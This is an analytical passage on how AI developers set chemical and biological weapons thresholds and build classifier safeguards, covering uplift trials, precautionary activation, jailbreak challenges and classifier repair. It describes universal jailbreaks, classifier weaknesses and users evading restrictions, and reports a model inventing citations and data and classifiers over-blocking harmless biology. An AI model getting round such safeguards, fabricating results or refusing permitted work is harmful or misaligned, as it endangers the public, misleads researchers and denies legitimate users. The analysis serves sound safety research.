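Anthropic's policy defines "catastrophic risk" as the most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's existence or the destabilisation of global systems. For new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic is concerned with events at least as bad as COVID-19. A radiological attack would almost certainly be less severe, which fits Williams and Freund's suggestion that Anthropic no longer expects radiological and nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe. Their suggestion fits nuclear weapons less well, because a nuclear explosion in a major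 city might well destabilise global systems. Anthropic may instead think that its models add little to the nuclear danger.

The policy could cover nuclear weapons again through another threshold, for models that automate or dramatically speed up research. Anthropic lists weapons development and energy among the fields where this could be dangerous, but for now it evaluates only AI research, which it considers easier to assess.

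Anthropic still does some work on the categories missing from its voluntary policy. A separate document, written to meet its legal duties, describes how it assesses and reduces all four threats, and the company has worked on nuclear safeguards with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). But people who read only the voluntary policy would not learn at what point Anthropic would consider a model's nuclear knowledge too dangerous. The policy requires regular risk reports that explain how the company decides which catastrophic risks to assess, so Anthropic could use them to explain why it left those categories out.

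### Comparing a rare catastrophe with a likelier attack

The five criteria are pass-or-fail, so a company can use them to decide whether to track a risk, but not which safeguard to build first. For that, it also needs a rough estimate of how likely each attack is and how much a safeguard would help. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose a model without safeguards creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a deliberate pandemic that kills a million people. That is 100 expected deaths a year, the average over a very large number of such years. If a safeguard costs $10 million a year and stops half of the attempts, it prevents 50 expected deaths a year, or 5 for every $1 million.

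The same model also creates a 1 in 50 chance each year of a chemical attack that kills 200 people, or 4 expected deaths a year. A chemical safeguard costs $4 million and also stops half the attempts, so it prevents 2 expected deaths, or 0.5 for every $1 million. The chemical attack is 200 times as likely, but the pandemic safeguard still prevents ten times as many expected deaths per dollar.

Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

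| Changed assumption | Pandemic safeguard: expected deaths prevented per $1 million | Chemical safeguard: expected deaths prevented per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 5 | 0.5 |
| The chance of a pandemic is 1 in 200,000 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| The pandemic safeguard stops only 4% of attempts | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| The company already has the pandemic safeguard, and another $10 million would raise the share it stops from 50% to 54% | 0.4 | 0.5 |
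| The chemical safeguard reuses existing systems and costs only $200,000 | 5 | 10 |
| The chance of a chemical attack is 1 in 4 | 5 | 6.25 |

Every change in the table reverses the ranking, but some are much easier to believe than others. A 1 in 4 chance would mean a deadly AI-assisted chemical attack about every four years. But nobody can reliably tell a 1 in 10,000 chance of a pandemic from a 1 in 200,000 chance, because there is no record of such attacks to count. Smaller errors can also add up. If the true chance is 1 in 40,000 and the safeguard stops only a fifth of attempts, the two safeguards are equally good value.

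Reusing existing systems is also realistic, but the saving in the table is probably too high, because chemists would still have to do the specialist work. The comparison should also include the legitimate questions that each safeguard would block.

The averages also don't show how likely each event is. Over ten years, the chance of the pandemic is about 0.1%, while the chance of at least one chemical attack is about 18%. A company that protects only against the pandemic is therefore much more likely to have to explain why it ignored chemistry than to see its safeguard prevent a disaster. Its decision would be hard to defend after an attack, even if it was right.

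### The case for shifting attention to likelier attacks

In a TIME opinion piece, *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue that AI safety work has become too focused on a lone terrorist with a virus. They welcome the work on pandemics but think companies pay too little attention to chemical weapons, biological agents that don't spread between people, and improvised explosives. They also worry about states and organised terrorist groups. In their view, companies and governments need to give more weight to "more probable AI-enabled threats, not just the most apocalyptic ones".

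Hersman and Nelson don't estimate how much more probable these attacks are, and the example shows that a higher probability isn't enough by itself to justify putting them first. But they want attention to shift from where it is now, which doesn't require reversing the whole ranking, so the relevant comparison is what the next dollar would achieve against each threat. In the example, a company that has already built the pandemic safeguard gains more by adding a chemical one than by slightly improving what it has. The largest developers seem to be in this position, since they have worked on biology for years.

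Hersman and Nelson argue that a model needs separate tests for chemical and biological misuse, because making a chemical weapon involves different technical steps from making a virus. They complain that some companies publish tests of whether their models could help cause a pandemic but give no details on chemical or explosive attacks. If they are right about separate tests, a company with good biological safeguards may still have weak chemical ones. That would strengthen the case for starting on chemical safeguards soon, since early work on a neglected problem often brings the largest gains.

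Hersman and Nelson also argue that someone who asks an AI model about a chemical attack today may be practising for a biological one. Suppose that the chemical safeguard in the example also exposes 4% of the would-be pandemic attackers whom the pandemic safeguard misses. That would prevent another 2 expected deaths, doubling the chemical safeguard's value to 1 expected death prevented per $1 million. It would still rank below the first pandemic safeguard, but well above the small improvement at 0.4. Hersman and Nelson give no evidence of how often attackers move from one weapon to another, so the 4% could easily be far too high.

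The concern about states is harder to turn into safeguards. A state may be able to run an open-weight model, steal a closed one or train its own, and a company's classifiers would do little in any of these cases. Protecting model weights would help against theft, but that isn't a reason to address chemical misuse before biological misuse.

Those who would prioritize severity can reply that the pandemic in the example kills 5,000 times as many people as the chemical attack, so it would have to be 5,000 times less likely for the two to have the same expected harm. A pandemic also leaves less room for correction. After a chemical attack, hospitals can treat the survivors, police can investigate, and developers can fix the safeguard that failed, whereas the harm from a new contagious agent may keep growing while people are still working out what happened. OpenAI's fifth criterion reflects this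 concern, although an immediate harm can also satisfy it.

AI may also add more to the biological threat than to the chemical one, since a lack of materials probably holds back chemical attackers more than biological ones. Even if chemical attacks are more common overall, AI might not add more of them than biological attacks, and the value of a safeguard on the model depends only on the attacks AI would add.

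Severity can't be the only criterion, or nuclear weapons would be near the top of every list. OpenAI put them on its research list even though it considers them far more severe than radiological weapons, partly because of the physical barriers. That is an argument about probability, and a company that makes it for nuclear weapons can't dismiss probability when someone raises it as a reason to prioritize chemical weapons.

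The most defensible order is probably to build solid biological safeguards first, then extend them to chemistry before spending heavily on small improvements to the biological ones. How soon to make that switch depends on information that no single organisation has. Hersman and Nelson note that companies lack the classified intelligence needed to understand who is planning attacks, while governments lack the companies' data on suspicious users. They propose partnerships in which people with the right clearances could look at both.

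## Deciding when the safeguards must be in place

A company can make biology its top priority and still release a dangerous model before the biological safeguards are ready. To prevent this, developers tie their safeguards to capability thresholds. The deadline for a safeguard then depends on what the model can do rather than on a set date, so it can arrive early if the next model is more capable than expected.

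OpenAI's deadlines for safeguards against biological and chemical weapons depend on a model's capability level. When a model reaches "High", safeguards against misuse must work before the company releases it, and protections for its weights must be in place during development. At "Critical", safeguards must be in place during development even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. The company also promises to start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding.

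Developers need to start early because building a safeguard can take longer than the time between model releases. If a classifier takes eight months to build and a company releases a new model every four months, work has to begin two releases before the model that needs it. Anthropic was already developing its ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024, seven months before it first used them.

### How the thresholds differ

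| Level | Who gets the help | What the model makes possible | What falls due |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | Misuse safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | An expert develops a highly dangerous new threat, or the model and connected equipment produce a biological threat without human help | Safeguards during development |
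| Anthropic, CBRN-3 (until February 2026) | People with a basic science or engineering background | Obtaining, producing or deploying any CBRN weapon | ASL-3 protections |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | Making or obtaining, and deploying, a known chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage | ASL-3 protections or better |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-funded team without a world-leading specialist | Designing and deploying a new chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential | Protections of ASL-3 strength over more uses, and advice to policymakers |
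| Google DeepMind, main CBRN level | People with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm on a severe scale | Safeguards and a safety case |

OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's CB-1 are similar in that both concern a model helping someone with roughly a science degree with an existing type of weapon. But OpenAI compares that help with the tools available in 2021, and its definition covers only creating the threat. Anthropic's definition also covers deploying the weapon, which must have serious potential for catastrophe. A model that helped only with production might therefore reach High without reaching CB-1.

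Google DeepMind's main level depends on expected harm, so the company has to estimate both what the model can do and how many people would try to misuse it.

None of the definitions contains a figure for uplift, so "significant" or "meaningful" help could mean 50% more successes or ten times as many. Even after a perfect trial, a company would have to decide whether the uplift it had measured met the definition.

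OpenAI also uses the results of its biological tests to decide whether a model has reached High or Critical for the joint category. An advantage is that chemical safeguards become due at the same time as biological ones, without separate chemical tests. However, OpenAI might not notice if a model crossed the threshold by improving greatly at chemistry alone.

### Anthropic's revision of the novel-weapons threshold

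Anthropic revised CB-2 on 26 May 2026 to make the threshold "better track the threat model of concern". The current wording is more specific than most. Anthropic gives the example of a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international programmes. To meet the threshold, the model has to replace a specialist of whom there might be a few hundred in the world. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

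These details make CB-2 easier to test, but the word "substitute" also makes the threshold hard to meet. A model that makes a team of experts faster and more likely to succeed, without replacing anyone, doesn't cross it. It would have been harder to show that such a model fell below Anthropic's earlier threshold for help to state weapons programmes.

Two weeks after the revision, Anthropic released a model that it judged to be just short of CB-2. The timing is awkward because a threshold is supposed to be fixed before anyone knows the result, but it doesn't show that Anthropic chose the wording to suit the model. The company also published a marked-up copy so that outsiders could compare the two versions.

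### Automated tests and expert judgment

Directly testing whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon would mean making one, so developers use proxy evaluations, which test a related skill that is safer to measure. OpenAI runs automated proxy evaluations on every model its framework covers and decides in advance what score would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. If the results are unclear, its Safety Advisory Group can ask for a "deep dive", which might involve expert red-teaming or a laboratory study.

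OpenAI runs its tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best supporting tools it has. It still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, since users may later find ways to draw out more.

Automated tests are easy enough to repeat for every release, but models become too capable for them to remain useful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Mythos 5, which the company gives only to vetted partners, and Claude Fable 5, the same model with extra safeguards for general use. Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on a virology troubleshooting test where experts average 0.22.

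Scores can also fall for reasons other than a loss of ability. On one of two long virology tasks, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, slightly below both an older model's score and the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. Its answers were shorter and often skipped small steps that earned marks. Anthropic did not treat the lower score as a real loss of ability, which seems right, but this means that even a simple score needs interpretation.

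For new weapons, Anthropic needs to know whether a model can do original design work. In one test, Mythos 5 received unpublished genetic sequences with measurements of how well they performed, then had to predict the performance of other sequences and design better ones. Anthropic compared its results with those of 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. Mythos 5 beat the 90th percentile of human scores at prediction, and one of its eight design attempts beat the best human. However, the people had only two or three hours, and Anthropic describes the skill as necessary but not sufficient for the danger it has in mind.

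In expert red-teaming, specialists work with the model across the whole process and judge how much it helped, which can reveal strengths and flaws that a multiple-choice test would miss. Those who tested Mythos 5 thought it made expert research faster and broader, and some compared it to a knowledgeable specialist. They also found that it tended to propose complicated designs over simple ones that were more likely to work, invented some citations and data, and presented plans so optimistic that reviewers repeatedly made it retract them. It often identified a scientific flaw in a request but carried out the request anyway.

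Anthropic considers the results of a harmless plant biology exercise the strongest single sign that Mythos 5 might be near CB-2. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Independent experts estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

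Anthropic interprets this to mean that the model cancelled out the advantage of specialist knowledge. That may be true, but there were only six teams. If luck alone decided the ranking, two non-specialist teams would take the top two places one time in five. Every team also had the model, so nobody knows how far ahead the specialists would have been without it.

### The largest laboratory trial

Controlled trials provide the missing comparison. Anthropic's planning trials made it on paper, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) made it in a laboratory, with 153 novices over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

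The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers, and 76 people to use only the internet. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus that does not cause disease. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a stock list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them.

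The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with the models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Other results were more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the gap was wider, at 79.7% against 62.5%, and statistically significant. The group with models also finished this task about six days sooner. The researchers split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models was ahead on 21 of them.

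Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the evidence from all the tasks, in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that the models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are also compatible with the models making success about a quarter less likely. They put the probability that the models helped at all at 85.5%.

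The trial found no significant difference, but it was too small to show that the models didn't help. The researchers had planned for about 19% of people to complete the core tasks without the models and 40% with them. At the success rates they actually saw, a trial of this size would miss a doubling of the odds nearly two times in three. The result is still evidence against the more alarming expectations, because an average effect much above 2.6 times looks unlikely for these models and these users.

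The models were least useful when participants needed exact answers. They often gave wrong genetic sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and novices would have had trouble noticing. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

Computer-based tests give very different results. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The novices with language models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. Accuracy on a problem set and success in a laboratory are different measures, so the two multiples aren't strictly comparable. Still,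 a developer that relies only on written tests will probably overestimate how much its model helps a beginner in the laboratory.

### What the trial cannot show about later models

Participants in the laboratory trial started with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available partway through. The last session was in August 2025, and the results came out in February 2026. By the time Anthropic released Mythos 5, less than four months later, the results described an old generation of models.

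Some of the reasons for the modest result may also be temporary. Later models may make fewer mistakes with genetic sequences, and people are likely to get better at asking for help. In the trial, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded a picture of their work, although the models could have examined one. Hong and colleagues warn that their estimate may not be suitable as a worst case. However, they supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to find, and better models would not make that part of the trial more realistic.

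The trial also provides almost no evidence about CB-2, because it tested beginners. An expert can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, so a model that adds little for a student could still help a research team a lot. The 1.4 figure is more useful as a baseline for CB-1, because repeating the same tasks with newer models could show whether the effect had grown.

### Acting before there is proof

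Anthropic faced this uncertainty in May 2025, when it was preparing to release Claude Opus 4. Its rules at the time required stronger protections unless it could show that a model was far enough below the threshold. Companies call it a precautionary activation when they apply protections without knowing whether a model has reached the threshold.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company had found its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, well below the CBRN-3 threshold but expected later models to come close. It decided to protect its next top model even if it had not yet established that the protections were necessary. That model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better on proxy tests, and some outside red-teamers reported that it behaved differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic still had not determined whether it crossed the threshold. The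 smaller Claude Sonnet 4 improved less and did not get the new protections.

The case for activating the protections rested mainly on biological risks, and the first classifiers covered only biological weapons. So safeguards against biological weapons came first, even though the threshold applied equally to all four categories.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse websites and carry out tasks for the user. It treated the product as High for biological and chemical weapons, but acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. This was the first time it had applied that level to a release. The decision was a reasonable use of the framework, under which the Safety Advisory Group is supposed to consider all the available evidence, not only test scores.

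### The judgments of 2026

A year after Opus 4, the precaution had become routine for known weapons. Anthropic wrote that it was hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5 had reached CB-1, but that it would assume so without compelling evidence to the contrary. It also now spends less effort determining whether a model has reached a threshold when the matching safeguards are already running. This saves time but gives outsiders less information about how dangerous the models have become.

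CB-2 was much harder to judge. The evidence that Mythos 5 had crossed this threshold included the plant exercise, the sequence tests and reports from experts that the model had done work they would otherwise have taken to a consultant. But the model's original ideas were weak and its strategic judgment was poor. In a separate trial, five three-person teams used the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and every plan still had critical gaps. Anthropic also gave less weight to impressive test results because, in its experience, AI systems do worse in real work than on well-defined tasks.

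The company concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold for novel weapons, but warned that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers and might already be able to replace a world-class expert in a few areas. Even so, it then addressed part of the danger by adding new classifiers to Fable 5 that restrict advanced biology.

Anthropic's plan for models that cross CB-2 is to apply protections of ASL-3 strength to a wider set of uses and to work with policymakers on early detection. The new classifiers already provided some of that wider coverage. The largest remaining gap was security. Anthropic thought that a determined and sophisticated state would have a significant chance of getting at the unprotected biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights. A finding that Mythos 5 had crossed CB-2 would not have forced Anthropic to close that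 gap, because it has not promised to do so alone.

Anthropic has reached the same conclusion about later models. In July, it treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. In September, it judged Mythos 5.1 the same way "with some uncertainty", and it released Fable 5.1 with the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for the Mythos 5.1 decision and pointed out that the decision depends heavily on labor-intensive evaluations. These are slow and involve few people, and a new model now arrives every few months.

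### Early activation or waiting for proof

The best argument for acting early is that developers need practice running safeguards. Anthropic expected the first version of its safeguards to have faults and wanted to find them before the protection was essential. A company that waits for proof that its model is dangerous will already be selling that model, with a safeguard it has never used on real customers. A company that acts early can also remove the safeguards later. Anthropic said it might do this for Opus 4 if the model turned out to be below the threshold.

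A developer may also never get useful proof that a model is dangerous, since the only conclusive evidence would be an attack. But it doesn't need to be sure. In the invented pandemic example, a $10 million safeguard prevented 50 expected deaths a year. If there is only a 1 in 5 chance that the model is capable enough to create that danger, the safeguard prevents 10 expected deaths a year, or 1 for every $1 million. That is still twice as many per dollar as the chemical safeguard in the same example. The chemical safeguard would be better value only if the chance fell below 1 in 10.

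That sum leaves out legitimate users, who bear much of the burden of false alarms. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Fable 5 users are sent to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, for a "sometimes comically" broad range of biological questions. Anthropic acknowledged that it had put robust, wide coverage first so that it could launch sooner, and planned to make the classifiers more precise later. Users still get an answer from a capable model in Anthropic's apps, and vetted scientists can apply for access to the biological capabilities of Mythos 5, but a student or a small laboratory may find it hard to qualify.

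The case for activating safeguards early is strong for known weapons, because the safeguards can block a fairly narrow set of answers. It is weaker for novel weapons, because the capabilities that worry Anthropic also make the model valuable for developing new medicines. For novel weapons, a developer should probably still act before it has proof, but start with the narrowest restrictions that cover the danger and widen them as the evidence grows. It should also decide in advance what evidence would allow it to relax them, because a precaution can easily become permanent otherwise. By June 2026, Anthropic was using its ASL-3 classifiers on all its recent frontier models.

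## Building the first safeguards against biological weapons

The best documented first safeguards are the ASL-3 protections that Anthropic released with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Their classifiers at first covered only biological weapons, so Anthropic could plan for one kind of attacker and one body of science while it considered whether to add other categories.

### The attacker Anthropic had in mind

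Anthropic's rules required safeguards that made a model "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" it. The company couldn't turn this into a target number, because there are no statistics on AI-assisted weapons attacks. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic interpreted the rule as a requirement to identify the most likely routes by which AI could help someone obtain and use a weapon, and to put significant obstacles in the way. It acknowledged that a stricter reader might want protection against every route. Anthropic's interpretation is reasonable but easier to satisfy, and the company itself judged whether it had satisfied it.

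In this view, the most likely attacker has roughly a science degree and no experience with weapons. After consulting biosecurity experts, Anthropic concluded that such a person would face a slow process with many chances to fail, and would need to ask a model dozens of questions over weeks or months. Anthropic explains that the safeguards are therefore not meant to hide every isolated fact found in a textbook, although they often do.

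This is why universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on most questions in a domain, worry the company more than tricks that work once. Suppose a project has ten steps and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each. The chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. With a universal jailbreak that works 95% of the time, that chance rises to about 60%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar model and bases the 60% chance per step on its most successful tester. Real attackers can try again and real steps aren't independent, so the true gap is probably smaller. But novices have trouble telling a good answer from a bad one, which makes reliability especially valuable to them.

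A jailbreak must also leave the model's abilities intact, and many don't. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how well Claude Opus 4 answered very hard science questions under two attacks. Its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. The difference concerned them because it suggests that somebody could find another attack that does less damage.

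The assumption about weeks or months is the weakest part of the plan. Anthropic admits that someone might quickly get a good plan from the model and then carry it out alone, but it left such brief use out of its main analysis. That omission is a little uncomfortable because, in Anthropic's own trials, two days with Claude were enough to improve people's plans a lot. Turning a plan into a weapon is still much harder, though, and Anthropic expects the safeguards to reduce this risk too, but with less confidence.

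### From written rules to a working classifier

Anthropic began by writing a set of rules, which it calls a constitution. The rules sort uses of the model into prohibited uses, uses that could be legitimate but are also relevant to the threat, and clearly permitted uses. Sharma and colleagues published an example for chemistry that allows explaining high-school chemistry but prohibits scaling up the production of restricted chemicals. They found that the rules on permitted uses were essential for keeping false positives down.

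Anthropic then had a model without refusal training write example questions covering all the rules, along with harmful and harmless replies. Software translated and paraphrased these examples, or rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks. The company also had a language model invent new attacks, and it added ordinary questions that contractors had written. With this method, a developer doesn't have to collect real requests for weapons advice. It can also change a rule and generate new examples to match, which is the main reason developers can adapt the technique from one weapon category to another. Because every example depends on the rules, an error in the rules will also spread to the examples.

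Anthropic then trained two language models on the examples. An input classifier checked what the user had written. An output classifier scored the reply token by token (a word or part of a word) as the model produced it, and the system cut the reply off if the score passed a set limit.

Training the output classifier was harder than it sounds. Each example carries one label, harmful or harmless, for the whole reply, but the classifier has to decide before it has seen the end. It also can't change its mind, because a reply that has stopped stays stopped. Sharma and colleagues dealt with this by changing what the classifier was graded on during training:

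graded score = (1 − ω) × current score + ω × highest score so far

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. Early on, the classifier learns from every token, which keeps training stable. Later, a single high score counts against the classifier for the rest of the reply, as it would in use.

Sharma and colleagues reran a sample of testers' attack prompts to see what each part contributed. Only about 16% succeeded even against a model with no safety training, probably because testers had altered the questions so much. Refusal training lowered this to about 14%. Adding the input classifier cut it to 2%, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5%.

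The software around a classifier can fail as well. In one case, a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the reply, so a tester seemed to have found a universal jailbreak.

### False positives and computing costs

The first prototype was unusable as a product. It covered all four weapon categories and was very hard to bypass, but it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

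Sharma and colleagues then built a version with smaller classifiers and many more permitted uses, using rules about chemical weapons. It blocked over 95% of a large set of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the model's refusal training alone. It refused an extra 0.38% of conversations, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000, which was not a statistically significant increase. It also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

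With the improved method, the broader rules for all four categories produced a false-positive rate of about 1.74%, more than four times the rate for the narrower rules. The two sets of rules differ in other ways, so breadth doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, the result is some of the best evidence that covering all four categories at once leads to more false positives, and it supports starting with a narrow set of rules.

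Anthropic's 2026 successor needs much less computing power. Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the two classifiers with one that reads each reply together with the question, since a reply can look harmless on its own. This was more robust but used 50% more computing power. To reduce that, they had a small classifier check everything and pass only suspicious conversations to a larger one. In the final version, a linear probe on the model's internal activity does the first check. It passes on about 5.5% of traffic, and the system then combines both scores, weighting the probe at 55% and the larger classifier at 45%.

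Judging unfinished replies is a problem for the probe too. If two conversations share the same innocent opening and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe to rate the opening as 50% likely to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each position in the text by the exponential of the probe's score there, so a position that scores 2 counts about 55 times as much as one that scores −2. The innocent opening then has almost no influence, and training penalizes confident false alarms heavily. They also average the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word can't set off the probe.

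In the table, a serious failure is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost, older design = 100 | Serious failures found | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both sides | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
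| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing power is the clearest improvement. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add only about 1% to the computing power needed to run Claude Opus 4.

The company also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop, which is true compared with the 0.38% rate of early 2025. But the version of the older design in the table had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so the new architecture accounts for a drop of about a third. The version without a probe had an even lower rate.

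The evidence on robustness is weaker than it appears. If the final system were no better than the older design, testers would have found about 3.7 serious failures on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. This estimate treats the attempts as independent, which they weren't. No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system in over 1,700 hours of trying. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the version without a probe, although this took substantial effort and automated tools.

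An average over all traffic also hides how often the system wrongly refuses biologists. In a hypothetical case where 1% of conversations are about biology and all the false positives fall among them, an overall rate of 0.05% means that the system wrongly refuses one biology conversation in twenty. Cunningham and colleagues did find that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

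### The public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a prototype safeguard on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants had to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons in detail, and they received automated feedback on whether each answer was good enough. Of the 339 people who passed the first question, four passed all eight. Anthropic estimates that these four needed at least 33 hours each, and an average of 50.

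According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days. Four people later did, but the company judged that only one of them had found a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on every question. Another was a borderline case, and the other two had used more than one method.

Most of the winning answers were also incomplete. Averaged over the eight questions, successful jailbreaks produced about 70% as many of the expected details as a model without safeguards. But participants moved on once they passed a question, so they might have got more details if they had kept going. On one question, the jailbroken answers were slightly more detailed than the unprotected model's.

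Thirty-three hours is less than a working week, which isn't much for someone planning a project of several months. But these people were skilled and got instant feedback from a grader. Someone who wanted to use the answers would have to test them in a laboratory, which takes far longer.

There are several reasons why the results don't transfer directly to the classifiers that Anthropic released in May:

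- The released classifiers were smaller, and Anthropic tuned them to produce fewer false positives, so they may have been easier to beat.
- They blocked biological content, whereas the challenge was about chemistry. Some questions are much easier to get answered than others, even within one field.
- Classifiers like these were still unusual. Attackers have had time to learn since then, and so have defenders.
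- Anthropic didn't repair the prototype during the week, as it would with a real product.

Anthropic tested the new classifiers separately before release. They blocked every prompt or reply from one of the company's own trials on planning a biological attack. On two public tests of hazardous biology knowledge, they blocked 64.6% and 72.3%. Both public tests leave out the most dangerous material, and a classifier with narrow rules should let some of the rest through, so these lower figures are less worrying than they seem.

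The company also collected attacks that had extracted harmful detail from a model during earlier testing. The new classifiers blocked 98.3% of them, compared with 93.1% for the system that had withstood thousands of hours of attacks. This is encouraging, but testers had developed those attacks against an early version of the classifiers, which gives later classifiers an advantage. New attacks designed against the released system could succeed at a quite different rate.

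### Noticing failures and repairing them

Anthropic assumed that some jailbreaks would get through, so it also planned how to find and fix them. A second set of classifiers reviews conversations afterwards. These can be larger and slower than the live ones because no user is waiting, but they can't stop an answer the model has already given. Anthropic also pays outsiders to report jailbreaks and hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for them.

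Once Anthropic knows about a jailbreak, it has a language model write many variations of it and trains the classifier on them. Anthropic tested this method on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming, split by date. Training on variations of the older half cut the success rate of attacks in the newer half from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and checking it took an hour or two, although deploying it could take days.

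The repair raised the false positive rate on a set of graduate-level biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thinks it could reverse this increase by adding more harmless advanced biology to the training data. If it doesn't, each round of repairs could make the model a little less useful to biologists, even if the average false positive rate across all users barely changes.

With all these measures, Anthropic expected an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. Over a three-month project, that could still add up to between 9 and 18 days. The safeguards would therefore hinder someone who needs help throughout the laboratory work much more than someone who can get what they need in an afternoon, so their value depends heavily on the assumption that an attacker would need help for weeks or months.

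Monitoring has also led Anthropic to act against users. In 2026 it cut off several people, according to the Tom's Guide article *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, which relays a New York Times report. They had reportedly got around its geographic restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work. Anthropic doesn't know whether they meant harm. It seems to have based its decision on their pattern of behaviour as much as on the science.

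### Broad blocking and its repair

Anthropic deliberately gave up precision when it launched Claude Fable 5. The classifiers sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company then spent several weeks rewriting the constitution with advice from outside experts, spelling out harmless uses in detail, and retraining the classifier. In its tests, this cut the number of biology questions going to the weaker model, Claude Opus 5, by about 85%, which shows how much of the original blocking was unnecessary, at least in hindsight. People asking about symptoms or laboratory results should notice the difference most. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so professional biologists can't yet use Fable 5 for much of their research.

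Anthropic says getting the classifier right before release would have delayed the model by weeks or months. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that, in the meantime, some users' sessions stopped mid-task over harmless requests.

### OpenAI's approach

OpenAI first needed comparable safeguards for ChatGPT agent, in July 2025. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the systems OpenAI documented that year also had two tiers. A fast filter checks whether a conversation is about biology, and a classifier that uses more compute examines the conversations that are.

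Anthropic's probe checks for signs of harm or an attempted jailbreak, whatever the apparent subject. OpenAI's filter checks only whether a conversation is about biology, which is probably easier to get right and to explain. Biology students' homework therefore also goes to the second classifier, which is more careful but uses more compute, though most of it should pass. But if the filter misjudges the subject, the conversation never reaches that classifier. It is hard to tell which design is better without testing both on the same attacks.

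The two designs also require different work to add a weapon category. OpenAI would need a filter for the new subject and a classifier that can assess it. Anthropic would need new rules and new examples for both the probe and the classifier.

### Letting scientists through

To reduce the cost to legitimate researchers, both companies relax their safeguards for users they have vetted.

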